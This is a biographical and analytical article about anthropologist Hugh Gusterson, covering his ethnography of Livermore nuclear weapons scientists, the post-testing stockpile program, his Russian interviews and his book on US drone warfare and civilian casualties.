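# Hugh Gusterson: anthropologist of nuclear weapons, drones and military technology

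## Career, university posts and the turn from activism to fieldwork

Hugh Gusterson is a British-born anthropologist who studies the people and institutions behind modern weapons, especially American nuclear weapons scientists. He teaches at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, with a joint appointment in anthropology and public policy. He has written three books alone and co-edited six more, on subjects from hydrogen bombs to drones and automated decisions. He has also written a long-running column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers. He openly criticizes US military policy and the military's attempts to recruit anthropologists.

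Weapons designers are an unusual subject for an anthropologist. The discipline's main method is ethnography, in which the researcher lives or works among a group for a long time, observing and interviewing its members. In the early 1980s that usually meant going abroad. Gusterson told the *New York Times* interviewer Claudia Dreifus in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002) that anthropologists who stayed home "studied down", working among ghetto residents or welfare mothers. He instead did what anthropologists call studying up, which is ethnography among people who hold power, such as scientists, officers or officials.

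One difficulty of studying up is that powerful people can keep a researcher out. Gusterson, who had no security clearance, never got further into the Livermore laboratory than its cafeteria. The ethics are also less settled, as anthropologists have tended to worry much less about harm to elites than about harm to vulnerable people. Gusterson made that mistake himself when he interviewed Russian weapons scientists in the mid-1990s without thinking through the risks to them or to himself, according to the abstract of his recent article in UBC's notice *I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists*.

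A few other terms recur in his work. The weapons laboratories are the US government sites that design nuclear weapons, chiefly Los Alamos in New Mexico, which produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Lawrence Livermore, about an hour east of San Francisco. Most of the scientists he met defended their work by citing deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Militarism, the broadest target of his criticism, refers to the habits, institutions and beliefs that make preparing for war seem normal and necessary. Counterinsurgency is the military and political effort to defeat an armed rebellion that lives among a civilian population. It became an issue for anthropologists when the US government sought their help in Iraq and Afghanistan.

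### From the freeze campaign to Livermore

Gusterson grew up in England and earned a BA in history at Cambridge, then a master's degree in anthropology at the University of Pennsylvania. Before Stanford admitted him for a doctorate in African anthropology, he worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race by getting both sides to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. He told Dreifus that he thought about the arms race whenever his mind was at rest. He had nightmares about nuclear war and for years expected to die in one.

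The campaign sent Gusterson to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer from Livermore. The oral history *Thomas Ramos* (Zierler, 2021) records that Ramos enlisted in the army after high school, served in South Korea and took up nuclear physics on orders from West Point. Gusterson was "shocked to discover that I really liked him, as a person". He had never met anyone on the other side before, though he was devoting his life to undoing their work. He began to wonder what kind of people they were, and then whether he might do his fieldwork at the Livermore laboratory, an hour's drive from Stanford, instead of in Africa.

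He moved to the town of Livermore in 1987 and stayed for two years or a little longer. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (1996) places the move three years after the debate, which would put the debate in about 1984. Dreifus has him studying weapons scientists "since 1984", but that seems to be when he had the idea, not when he began fieldwork. The introduction to an interview in the Ukrainian magazine Commons, *Military insubordination has saved the world from nuclear war several times* (2022), places the Livermore study in the mid-1990s, most of a decade too late.

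According to MIT News, Gusterson chose his subject because he thought the American debate on defense policy badly needed a cultural perspective, because he wanted anthropology to take on institutions of power in the West, and because he had been a protester himself.

The same article opens with the misleading claim that Gusterson now views weapons work as "important and honorable". In the passage it goes on to quote from his book *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson is reporting the view of Ramos, the man he was debating, who "believed passionately" that his own work was important and honorable.

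Gusterson's feelings about the bomb changed, by his own account, but his politics moved much less. He told Dreifus that over time he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and his bad dreams stopped. He compared himself to a monogamous anthropologist who spends years among polygamists and comes to find four wives natural. In a 2008 radio interview with Helen Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, he recalled a warhead designer who flatly denied that the United States had any treaty commitment to end the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he went home, photocopied the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mailed it to him. He also told Caldicott that a detached observer would have to count Russia and the United States as by far the treaty's largest violators. These remarks suggest that he came to like and understand his opponents but continued to disagree with them.

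### University posts

Gusterson received his doctorate from Stanford in 1991 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1992 to 2006. By 1996 he was an associate professor there in anthropology and science studies, which examines how scientists work and how their claims come to be accepted.

UBC's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, also lists an undated post at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The author note to Gusterson's *People of the Bomb* (2004) identifies him as both an associate professor at MIT and a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, so the two posts overlapped, at least on paper. A leave of absence or a shared appointment would explain the overlap, though that is a guess.

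From MIT he went to George Mason University in Virginia. He was still there in 2012, when *Guernica* published the Caldicott interview and described him as a current professor. By early 2015 he was professor of anthropology and international affairs at George Washington University in Washington, DC. He left for British Columbia in 2020. He remains affiliate faculty at George Mason's Carter School, which specializes in peace and conflict resolution.

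### Books

Gusterson's books rest on different kinds of evidence. *Nuclear Rites* and much of *People of the Bomb* are based on his own fieldwork, while *Drone* draws on testimony that other people had gathered and published. He and his colleagues mostly argue a case in the edited volumes.

He is the sole author of three:

- *Nuclear Rites: A Weapons Laboratory at the End of the Cold War* (1996): an ethnography of Livermore, on how scientists and engineers come to feel a vocation for nuclear weapons work.
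- *People of the Bomb: Portraits of America's Nuclear Complex* (2004): essays on weapons scientists, defense intellectuals and the militarization of American culture.
- *Drone: Remote Control Warfare* (2016): drone warfare as operators, victims, journalists, activists and lawyers have described it.

He co-edited six:

- *Cultures of Insecurity* (1999), with Jutta Weldes, Mark Laffey and Raymond Duvall: essays on how states and communities come to treat something as a danger.
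- *Why America's Top Pundits Are Wrong* (2005), with the anthropologist Catherine Besteman: anthropologists' replies to prominent commentators.
- *The Insecure American* (2009), also with Besteman: essays on insecurity in American life and what to do about it.
- *The Counter-Counterinsurgency Manual* (2009): a case for demilitarizing anthropology, issued under the name of the Network of Concerned Anthropologists, which Gusterson helped to found.
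- *The Militarization Reader* (2019): a collection of writings on militarism.
- *Life by Algorithms* (2019), again with Besteman: essays on automated and rule-bound procedures and the harm they do.

Some lists date *Nuclear Rites* to 1998, but that is the year of the paperback, which a bookseller's record dates to February. MIT News called the book "just published" in November 1996. *Life by Algorithms* is sometimes dated 2020, but Gusterson's profile at Costs of War, a Brown University research project on America's wars, gives 2019.

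### Offices and honours

Gusterson, who often criticizes how anthropologists deal with the state, has held office in the main bodies of his profession. He served on the executive board of the American Anthropological Association from 2009 to 2012 and co-chaired the committee that rewrote the association's ethics code in 2012. He has also sat on the council of the Society for Social Studies of Science.

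Gusterson was president of the American Ethnological Society, the oldest professional association of anthropologists in the United States and now a section of the American Anthropological Association. UBC dates his presidency to 2016–17, while other listings give 2015–17 or 2016–18. The 2018 end date looks wrong, since the association's *AAA Annual Report 2018* names Marc Edelman as the society's president.

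The John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation awarded Gusterson a fellowship in 2019 to finish a book on weapons science after the end of nuclear testing. George Washington University gave him its Trachtenberg Prize the same year. The Guggenheim Foundation's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, calls this a prize for scholarship, but the university's own notice, Columbian College of Arts and Sciences' *May 2019 Kudos* (2019), says it was for teaching and is presumably more reliable. *Drone* had already won a civil liberties prize from the Chicago-Kent College of Law. In 2020 the American Anthropological Association gave him its Anthropology in Media Award, chiefly for the more than sixty columns he had written for the *Bulletin*.

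According to the author note to *People of the Bomb*, the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a group associated with Lynne Cheney, named Gusterson one of the most dangerous intellectuals in the country.

### Current projects

The Guggenheim fellowship was meant to let Gusterson complete a book with the working title *Tinkering with Armageddon: Nuclear Weapons Science After the Cold War*. It covers how the United States came to give up nuclear testing and what weapons scientists did next. The last American test took place in 1992, and President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Designers' careers had revolved around tests, which showed whether a designer had understood the physics and were also used to train newcomers. Without tests, the laboratories turned to lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers that simulate parts of an explosion, and they now train designers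 who have never seen a bomb go off. Gusterson draws on years of fieldwork at Livermore and Los Alamos and on interviews with decision-makers in Washington.

Gusterson's third book on the weapons laboratories was very likely under way by 2002, when Dreifus mentioned a sequel to *Nuclear Rites* in progress. In a 2016 TEDx talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson said he was "just finishing up" the book that summer. *GW Professor Hugh Gusterson Named Guggenheim Fellow* (Mitchell, 2019) called it "long-planned". The Carter School's profile, *Hugh Gusterson*, which gives his British Columbia post and so dates from 2020 or later, still has him working on it, and UBC's list of his nine books does not include it. His account of the laboratories after testing is so far available only in talks and shorter pieces, such as "A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns", a 2005 chapter on three generations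 of weapons scientists.

His other recent research is less focused on nuclear weapons. He has been finishing a study of the polygraph, for which he trained as an examiner and interviewed both examiners and the people they tested. He also has a project on nuclear waste disposal in Australia, and UBC lists drug policy among his interests. He has continued to write about nuclear policy since moving to Canada. In a recent piece for the Toronto *Globe and Mail*, he and Allison Macfarlane, a geologist who once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that proposals for Canada to keep open the option of nuclear weapons are not as simple as they sound.

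## Fieldwork among nuclear weapons scientists

When Gusterson arrived in 1987, the Livermore laboratory was on the defensive. Police had arrested more than a thousand protesters at its gates in 1982. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended his country's nuclear tests for eighteen months and challenged the United States to do the same. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson writes that no arms control measure could have hurt Livermore more than a test ban, because its main product was tests. Other plants manufactured the weapons once a round of tests had fixed the design.

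### Meeting people without a clearance

Gusterson gained access to the scientists through a Stanford undergraduate whose father designed weapons at Livermore. He drove over one evening to ask the father whether the research was feasible. The father asked if he had brought a notebook, then talked for three hours about his aristocratic family in North Korea, his escape as a young man and his wish to join the struggle against communism. The next day he called with the names of five colleagues. Gusterson asked everyone he interviewed for more names, and soon had dozens of scientists willing to talk.

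He also tried to meet people by living as they did. He shared three homes in turn with laboratory employees, went to a different church most Sundays, joined the laboratory's singles group and played in its baseball and basketball leagues. He told Dreifus that he always identified himself and explained what he was doing. Gusterson usually says the fieldwork lasted two years, but the writer Paul Loeb, in his review of *Nuclear Rites*, *Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), says two and a half.

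Danny Yee pointed out in his 1998 review of Gusterson's book that secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people work. His account of how designers prepared and fired a test is therefore based on what they told him. Personal referrals also tend to lead to people who are willing to talk and are liked by others who are willing, so the sample probably underrepresents scientists who wanted nothing to do with an anthropologist.

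Gusterson also studied the laboratory's opponents and gave the anti-nuclear movement its own chapter in the book. He later told Drew Zackary, who interviewed him for the American Ethnological Society, that a responsible ethnographer should try to account for "all the different constructions of a reality". According to the book's publisher, the University of California Press, he concluded that scientists and protesters were alike in surprising ways, and that both groups reflected the hopes and anxieties of an increasingly threatened middle class. The book closes with fourteen pages of comments from nine of the people in it, including laboratory workers, church leaders and activists.

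### Who the scientists were

Gusterson had expected conservatives but found many liberals, some of whom had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. His description of the balance has shifted. In 1996 MIT News reported "an unexpected number" of liberals, in 2008 he told Caldicott that there was an interesting mixture, and in his 2016 TEDx talk he said that more of the scientists were liberal than conservative. None of these accounts includes a count, so it is safe to conclude only that liberals were common at Livermore. He found Los Alamos somewhat more Republican.

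The religious figures are more definite. MIT News put the share of active Christians at three-fourths, as Gusterson did with Caldicott, while in the TEDx talk he said about 70%. Both figures are probably too high for the laboratory as a whole, because he met many weapons scientists at church. Most of the Christians belonged to mainline denominations. McMaster University's *Writing Problems*, a web page that retells part of his 1995 essay "Becoming a Weapons Scientist", also lists atheists, Jews, Mormons and three Buddhists. A few evangelical designers troubled him because they thought their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire.

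Gusterson told Caldicott that women made up perhaps 6% or 7% of the weapons designers. This was slightly higher than their share of American physics doctorates in the 1980s, which he put at about 5%.

When Gusterson asked the scientists why they had taken the job, few talked about politics, and his first informant's anti-communism was not typical. They mentioned the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, which one man called "the ultimate toy shop". Many wanted to avoid the grant proposals and tenure battles of a university career. A professor who had trained several future weapons scientists told Gusterson that the kinder, gentler students went to the laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors.

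He also asked each scientist about the ethics of the work. Many told him he was lucky to have found them because, unlike their colleagues, they thought about ethics. Gusterson took this to mean that many scientists considered the question privately but had no place at the laboratory to discuss it together. They usually justified the work as deterrence and were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. Several thought it more ethical to design a hydrogen bomb than napalm or a land mine, because those weapons actually kill people. Most also trusted Western governments with the bomb and distrusted others, a view Gusterson attacked in a separate essay.

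### From secrecy to confidence in deterrence

In *Nuclear Rites* Gusterson tries to explain how intelligent and often liberal people become comfortable with weapons work. He starts with the Q clearance, the government's permission to handle nuclear weapons secrets, and treats the process of getting one as a rite of passage. A scientist with a clearance belongs to a select group and takes pride in its skill and patriotism. He also begins to police himself, for instance by avoiding peace activists' meetings. He cannot discuss his work with outsiders, including his wife. One woman learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Leaving is also difficult, because a designer may not be able to show his work to another employer.

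The nuclear test was the main event in this closed community. Designers competed to get their ideas onto the shot schedule, the list of tests the laboratory would carry out. Gusterson told Caldicott that by the late 1980s there were about eighteen tests a year, costing up to $50 million each. A leading designer might prepare for eighteen months and work seventy or eighty hours a week near the end. Some colleagues slept on cots in their offices, and wives called themselves "science widows".

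In Nevada, the team used a canister full of instruments to lower the device, which nobody called a bomb, down a deep hole. They then filled in the hole and withdrew to a control room. The instruments had a tiny fraction of a second to measure the explosion before it vaporized them, and the team saw only needles flickering on oscilloscopes. The ground usually collapsed into a crater within a few hours, and some designers still like to visit the craters from their own tests.

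Gusterson argues that nuclear tests were initiations for weapons designers as well as experiments. A new designer served an apprenticeship until he got a test of his own, and the results helped determine designers' standing in the laboratory.

A successful test also gave its designer a sense of mastery, because an enormous force had behaved as he predicted. Gusterson told Dreifus that "at a deep unconscious level" testing was where scientists convinced themselves that they controlled the weapons, rather than the weapons controlling them.

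His best illustration is a comparison of three scientists who had watched bombs explode above ground, before testing moved underground. The first was enthusiastic and called the sight "a very spectacular result". The second found it "just stunning" but also had a "very heavy feeling", and he had misgivings about his work from then on. The third crouched in terror, felt his heart pounding and wet himself. He had seen a smaller blast from just as far away, so the size of the explosion does not explain his fear. He could also discuss the technical side as well as anyone. He eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons.

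Gusterson argues that weapons work depends on abstraction from the human body, and that the third man lost this abstraction when he felt how frail his own body was. Three cases cannot prove this, and the third man may have had earlier doubts that affected how he remembered the blast. But the comparison suggests that underground testing mattered because a designer watching needles in a control room was unlikely to be frightened in that way.

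The laboratory's vocabulary also distanced scientists from the injuries that bombs cause. Gusterson told Caldicott that weapons scientists said people were "carbonized" rather than incinerated, and that they often described the bombs in terms of birth and babies. Some academics have interpreted the birth metaphors as a sign of male envy. The scientists replied that people describe any creative work that way, an explanation that seems at least as plausible.

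Finally, Gusterson argues that designers who have seen competent people control a bomb find it easier to believe that such people can also control an arms race. In a phrase Loeb quotes from the book, tests provide a "symbolic simulation" of "the system of deterrence itself".

This step is hard to check because people cannot report an inference they made unconsciously, though they can describe their exhaustion or pride in an interview. Gusterson himself ended his explanation to Dreifus by remarking that scientists just like to do experiments. One of his own cases also counts against this step. A former Vietnam protester told him that he had chosen to work on nuclear rather than conventional weapons when he left graduate school because he thought nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. If he remembered correctly, he believed this before he had designed anything. Tests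 probably strengthened a faith in deterrence that many recruits already had.

Interviewing people and living with them gives good evidence of how they justify their work to themselves and what they avoid thinking about, but it doesn't settle whether deterrence works. A designer could pick up his faith in deterrence from his colleagues and still be right. Finding out would require studying what leaders in several countries did in actual crises and why, and Livermore physicists know little more about that than anyone else.

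Some of the scientists disliked how Gusterson described them. While he was still in the field, one designer stopped talking to him because he had likened nuclear tests to rituals in something he wrote, not because of any anti-nuclear remark. The designer regarded the tests as pristine scientific experiments. Gusterson told Zackary that the episode taught him to tone down the anthropological language. Another designer came to one of his presentations in a loincloth and shook a goat's head with a rattle inside it every time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as satire on the anthropologist and his primitives, and counted the man among his favorites.

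### After the last test

If tests were an important source of the designers' confidence, the end of testing in 1992 should have shaken it. Gusterson wrote about what happened next in *People of the Bomb* and later essays.

He has reconstructed the decision in some detail. Senator Mark Hatfield attached a testing moratorium to the funding bill for a particle accelerator in Texas, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it because he thought he needed the accelerator to win the state. The law still allowed up to fifteen tests. Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary under Bill Clinton, worried that these would become a way to continue testing permanently, and in May 1993 she invited the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for them. To their consternation, she also invited three physicists who favored a ban. One was Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had long said publicly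 that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without tests. On the second afternoon, a director volunteered that the laboratories could manage if they received as much money not to test as they had received to test.

Gusterson interviewed ten people who were at the meeting, including O'Leary. They gave differing accounts, but all agreed that it went badly for the directors. This is some of his strongest evidence, because he could check each account against the others.

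The deal produced the stockpile stewardship program, which pays for the simulation equipment that replaced tests. Its annual budget grew from $4.5 billion at the start to more than $8 billion by about 2015. Before the deal, designers had talked about being thrown away, and one put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food". Much of the anxiety faded afterwards. Gusterson writes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not, and built a consensus among its staff around the new position.

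Older scientists told Gusterson that nothing could replace a live test. Younger ones were more willing to trust simulation, though he found them wistful about having missed something important. The title of his essay on three generations of designers, "A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns", suggests that he thinks their training has declined. The oldest men he interviewed had felt the heat of an explosion, and designers in the 1980s had at least seen a crater. Their successors at Los Alamos can walk around inside a projected image of an explosion, in a facility called the Cave. Gusterson said in the TEDx talk that this growing abstraction makes it easier to forget the damage the weapons can do.

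In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that his judgment is excellent. Kidder, who had wanted the laboratories to replace aging weapons with identical copies, objected that they were letting the designs evolve. Gusterson added that Livermore's giant laser, the National Ignition Facility, was producing less energy than simulations predicted and had missed its 2012 target for ignition. Ignition is the point at which a fusion experiment yields more energy than the laser puts in. The facility reached it in December 2022, which weakens Gusterson's example but does not address Kidder's objection.

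On Gusterson's last visit before the essay, the designers told him they still had great faith in the stockpile, based on experiments, computer codes and their agreement with one another. He argues that stewardship took over much of what tests used to do by giving Livermore new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to rank expert judgment. He may well be right, but this makes his theory difficult to disprove, because a collapse in confidence would have fitted it just as well.

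### Loeb's objections

Loeb admired Gusterson's sympathy for the designers and thought Gusterson could not have understood them so well without it, but he had two complaints about the book.

Gusterson argues that people who question the laboratory's mission have to embrace the bodily vulnerability that its scientists suppress, which is why doctors such as Caldicott, who could describe what a bomb does to human beings, were so effective. Loeb replied that the movement rested on more than personal fear. Activists he had interviewed for a book consistently told him that they expected to die one way or another, but were moved by the threat to the world they would leave behind.

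Loeb's correction seems fair, and Gusterson's own nightmares about the bomb may have misled him. But Loeb overstates the case if he means that Gusterson explained the movement by fear alone. According to the publisher, the book also links the movement's rise to changes in gender roles and the economy.

Loeb's more serious complaint was that Gusterson confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgment. The book draws on theorists such as Michel Foucault and treats the two sides as holding "competing regimes of truth". Loeb, who strongly believed the designers were wrong, wanted "a clearer and stronger moral voice". He proposed the duty to avoid causing pain as common ground, though he admitted the designers would say that deterrence prevents pain.

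Gusterson in effect replied some twenty years later, when Zackary asked why his book on drones was not more polemical. He said that an ethnographer who condemns half of the people in a social field is probably not doing ethnography well. He added that a polemic creates solidarity among readers who already agree but "totally turns off" the people it attacks, and he wanted to create dialogue. He had some evidence that his approach could reach people. A woman who had been estranged for years from her father, a weapons scientist, wrote to say that she had begun weeping while reading *Nuclear Rites*, then drove several hours to try to reconcile with him.

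This is a good defense of the book's tone, but it does not fully answer Loeb's point that a writer can describe people fairly and then say whether they are right. Gusterson has since done more of that himself. In his later book on drones, he put the most openly critical chapter at the end, hoping readers would trust him by then.

He also told Zackary that studying powerful people has become harder. When he started, the main problem was access. Now he also sees less room to write about elites with warmth, even critical warmth, because of political polarization and changes within anthropology.

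### The Russian interviews

In the mid-1990s, after his American fieldwork, Gusterson went to Russia and interviewed a handful of its nuclear weapons scientists. *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, an undated paper that seems to be from the late 1990s, describes what he learned from them and their American counterparts. The two groups had begun to meet through joint programs, which the US government funded largely to keep Russian warheads and uranium from being stolen or sold.

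At one point, the Russian scientists he met were owed three months' salary and were growing their own vegetables. They were disappointed that the state could no longer afford their life's work, and they envied Livermore its laser. They still told proud stories about the past, especially the claim that the Soviet Union had tested the first true hydrogen bomb. The Americans were amused by the Russians' old equipment but had an almost mystical respect for Russian theoretical physics.

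The American scientists were struck most by how familiar the Russians seemed. "They're just like us!" one Los Alamos man exclaimed, banging the table. A senior Russian described a joint experiment in which nobody could tell who came from which country, and everyone cheered when the data appeared. Gusterson called this outlook "militarist utopianism", the idea that weapons scientists on both sides formed a single community applying science for the good of humanity. He was skeptical of it and argued that it helped both states preserve their nuclear programs.

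He later decided that he had done the Russian research badly. His commentary "I was wrong when I studied Russian nuclear weapons scientists" appeared in the February 2025 issue of *American Ethnologist*, according to *The Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons*, a notice from UBC's public policy school (SPPGA). In the abstract, which UBC reprints, he admits two errors. The intellectual one was that he saw the Russians as variant weapons designers and not as Russians. The earlier paper partly bears this out. It mentions a Russian sense of backwardness that goes back to Peter the Great, but it organizes nearly everything around the comparison with Americans.

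He considers his other error, neglecting the risks, more serious, and blames it partly on anthropology's lack of concern for elites. Russia had been an enemy until recently, and surveillance and arbitrary detention were greater dangers there than in the United States. Even a weapons scientist who is powerful in most respects may be at serious risk from his own government if he talks to a foreigner.

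Gusterson writes that digital technology has removed one of the dangers, since researchers no longer have to carry sensitive notes across borders. But it has also created others. He told Zackary that mid-level officials now fear their superiors will find out about anything they do and hold it against them.

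## Drones and automated decisions, studied from published accounts

Gusterson's *Drone* (2016) relies mainly on operators' memoirs, journalism, reports by human rights groups and legal argument. He did not live or work among drone crews as he had among weapons scientists. He told Arielle Milkman, in the podcast episode *Drone* (2017), that his only participant observation was hanging around the edges of a few protests. MIT Press wanted a short book that would come out early in the debate. He said fieldwork would probably have made the book richer, but would have delayed it by four years.

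Because Gusterson worked from published accounts, he could bring together people he could not have met at any one field site. He opens the book with two strikes in Pakistan. In the first, CIA officials watch a Taliban leader, Baitullah Mehsud, resting on a rooftop with an intravenous drip, then see two missiles kill him and eleven others. The second strike killed Momina Bibi, a 67-year-old grandmother, while she was picking okra with her grandchildren, and her family describes it at a sparsely attended congressional hearing.

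Gusterson was limited to what people had made public. For the operators' side he leans heavily on one memoir, *Predator* by the pilot Matt Martin, and on a few former crew members who spoke to journalists. He also quotes a play and a Hollywood film about drone pilots, which can illustrate a feeling but are not evidence that real pilots have it. A serving operator, who appears in Milkman's podcast under the pseudonym Steve Lerman, complained that military rules keep crews quiet, so outside experts tell their story and "just don't get it right".

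### Why the military wanted drones

The two aircraft in the book are the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Each takes off from an airfield near the area it patrols. The local crew then hands control to a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence analyst in a trailer in the United States, who steer it through fiber-optic cables and a satellite link. Commanders, lawyers and other analysts can watch the same video from elsewhere. Operating one drone takes about 170 people.

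In *The Appeal of Drones*, an extract from the book, Gusterson gives four reasons for the military's enthusiasm. Drones can watch a place for a day or more, while a crewed plane runs low on fuel and a satellite soon passes by. They put no American pilot at risk, which also makes it easier to win public support for a war at home. They are also cheap, and they are precise because an operator can wait hours for a good shot.

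His figures date from 2015 or earlier. A Predator then cost about $4.5 million and a Reaper about $22 million, compared with $47 million for an F-16 and at least $148 million for the new F-35. Training a drone operator cost less than a tenth as much as training a fast-jet pilot. Remotely piloted aircraft grew from 5% of the US fleet in 2005 to 31% in 2012, and by the time he wrote, more than half of Air Force trainee pilots were learning to fly drones.

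Gusterson suggests that the United States turned to drones because its ground wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had gone so badly, and he doubts that their use was a sign of strength. A drone can't search a house, talk to villagers or hold territory. Insurgents also learned to hide under bridges and switch phones, and in 2009 some in Iraq used $29.95 software to watch unencrypted video from American drones.

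### Mixed and pure drone warfare

In what Gusterson calls "mixed" drone warfare, drones fly alongside ground troops and other aircraft in a recognized war zone, as in Afghanistan and Iraq. In "pure" drone warfare, the United States uses drones on their own in countries where it is not formally at war, such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The CIA or the military's special operations command usually runs these campaigns. Press coverage tended to focus on pure drone warfare, but about 80% of strikes took place over Afghanistan and Iraq.

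The distinction matters partly because American troops are in more danger in a mixed war. By April 2014 more than 6,800 had died in Iraq and Afghanistan, and none in Yemen or Pakistan. Drone crews in a mixed war spend much of their time protecting their own side, and failing to save American soldiers may trouble them as much as killing does.

Lerman told Milkman that the distinction was unhelpful because "there is no such thing as a drone-only war". Every mission depends on intelligence, satellites, other aircraft and some kind of force on the ground. He is surely right about that, and Somalia is an awkward case for Gusterson, since the United States also used special forces and cruise missiles there. But Lerman's objection does not address the legal difference between a war zone and a country at peace with the United States, which Gusterson's argument depends on most.

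An attack in Afghanistan in February 2010 shows how a mixed operation can go wrong. Civilians, including shopkeepers, students and people seeking medical treatment, set out before dawn in a convoy so that they could help each other if a car broke down. An American Special Forces team was nearby, and radio intercepts suggested that insurgents might attack it. A Predator followed the convoy for four and a half hours while its crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida and soldiers on the ground discussed who the travelers were. David Cloud of the *Los Angeles Times* later obtained transcripts of the crew's conversations, and Gusterson retells the case from Cloud's account.

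### Remote intimacy

Gusterson uses the term "remote intimacy" for the drone operator's combination of distance from and closeness to the people he watches. The operator is thousands of miles away, but he may watch them for days, and after a strike he has to keep looking to count the dead. Gusterson therefore thinks critics are half right when they say, as they often do, that killing by drone is like playing a video game. He told Milkman that the historian Joan Scott suggested the term "remote intimacy" over lunch when he was stuck on the chapter.

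Gusterson uses the idea against Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who argued that killing becomes easier as the distance from the victim grows. A missile officer in a Montana bunker is about as far from his victims as a drone operator but never sees them. Brandon Bryant, a former drone operator, described watching on an infrared screen as a man he had hit bled to death, until the body was the same color as the ground.

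Martin was satisfied to have killed an insurgent armed with a mortar, whom he had nicknamed "Rocket Man". But he was haunted by the old man who walked into the same explosion, and by two boys on a bicycle whom he killed in a later strike. The distance was the same each time, and Gusterson concludes that the operator's reaction depended on whether he thought the victim deserved to die.

This is a good argument against Grossman, though it relies on people who had painful stories to tell. The wider evidence is less dramatic. A 2011 Pentagon study of 840 drone operators found that nearly half were under high stress, but only 4% had full post-traumatic stress disorder. Lerman told Milkman that the work had not affected him much and that he knew few people who had suffered badly from it, though he did know two pilots who prayed together in the cockpit after each weapon they released.

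Operators also make up stories about the people they watch, a practice Gusterson calls remote narrativization. These stories can determine whether someone lives. Martin guessed that one building was a law office, though he could not make out the sign, which was in Arabic.

The crew following the 2010 convoy saw people who seemed to be kneeling, assumed they were praying, and took this as proof that they were insurgents. When one driver flashed his headlights at another, the pilot of a second aircraft said they were "signaling". The camera operator thought one object might be a rifle or a warm spot where someone had been sitting. Fifteen minutes later he and the pilot agreed it was a rifle.

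An analyst in Florida then reported seeing a child. The camera operator answered that he didn't think "they have kids out at this hour", and the crew decided that any children must be teenagers. By then the vehicles were driving away from the American soldiers, which the Americans took as an attempt to outflank them. After the attack, when the crew could see women and children in the wreckage, one crew member said there had been "no way to tell".

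The transcripts are some of the best evidence in the book because they record what people said at the time rather than what they later remembered. Gusterson writes that the participants confirmed one another's mistakes instead of questioning them. That isn't quite fair to the analysts in Florida, who raised a doubt that the crew explained away. We also can't infer from one disaster how often crews judge a scene correctly.

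### Ethical slippage

The analysts had counted 21 "military-aged males" in the convoy. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, banned that term the same year because he feared it implied that every adult man was a combatant. Gusterson sees such habits as part of "ethical slippage", his term for how actual targeting came to differ from the official account.

In 2008 President George W. Bush approved "signature strikes" on unidentified people who behaved like insurgents, although in the official account drones attacked known terrorists whose names appeared on a carefully reviewed list. Reuters reported in 2010 that of some 500 people the CIA believed it had killed by drone in two years, only 14 were top-tier militants and 25 were mid- to high-level organizers. Some crews carried out "double-tap" strikes, firing a second missile at people who came to rescue victims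 of the first, or at mourners at the victims' funerals. NATO's commander also ordered attacks on Afghan drug dealers, whether or not they had proven links to the Taliban.

Gusterson offers two explanations. One is that the CIA's inspector general warned in a 2004 report that officers might be prosecuted for torturing prisoners, which made killing suspects look more attractive than holding them. The other is that strikes made new enemies, so the target lists grew. A Pentagon study of 200 cases found that in the month after American forces eliminated a local insurgent commander, bomb attacks near his base rose by 40% on average. His replacement was often a relative who wanted revenge. In *The best books on Drone Warfare* (2016), Gusterson told Alec Ash that he didn't know how anyone could establish whether drones were a net gain or loss for the United States.

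"Slippage" suggests that the rules started out strict, but some of Gusterson's own examples count against that. In one early strike in Afghanistan, the CIA killed three men collecting scrap metal because one of them was tall and might have been Osama bin Laden. The first American drone strike in Pakistan, in 2004, killed a tribal leader whom the CIA regarded as mainly Pakistan's problem, in exchange for access to Pakistani airspace. The growth afterwards was mostly in the number of strikes and the range of people who counted as targets. The process was also reversible. Strikes in Pakistan fell sharply after 2010, and in 2013 the White House announced tougher rules.

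He uses this history to argue against "drone essentialism", the assumption that a weapon's technical features determine how people will use it. The same aircraft can kill more or fewer civilians depending on its crew's orders and training. According to the Elliott School of International Affairs' *Professor Hugh Gusterson Featured in Current Anthropology* (2019), he returned to both ideas in a 2019 article on drone warfare in Waziristan, the part of Pakistan where most of the strikes took place.

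### The dispute over civilian deaths

Afghan villagers said that the 2010 attack killed 23 civilians, including children aged three and four. The United States put the number at 15 or 16 but accepted that they were civilians. In Pakistan, American and local accounts often differed on whether the dead were civilians at all. Obama's counterterrorism adviser John Brennan claimed in 2011 that drone strikes had not caused a single civilian death.

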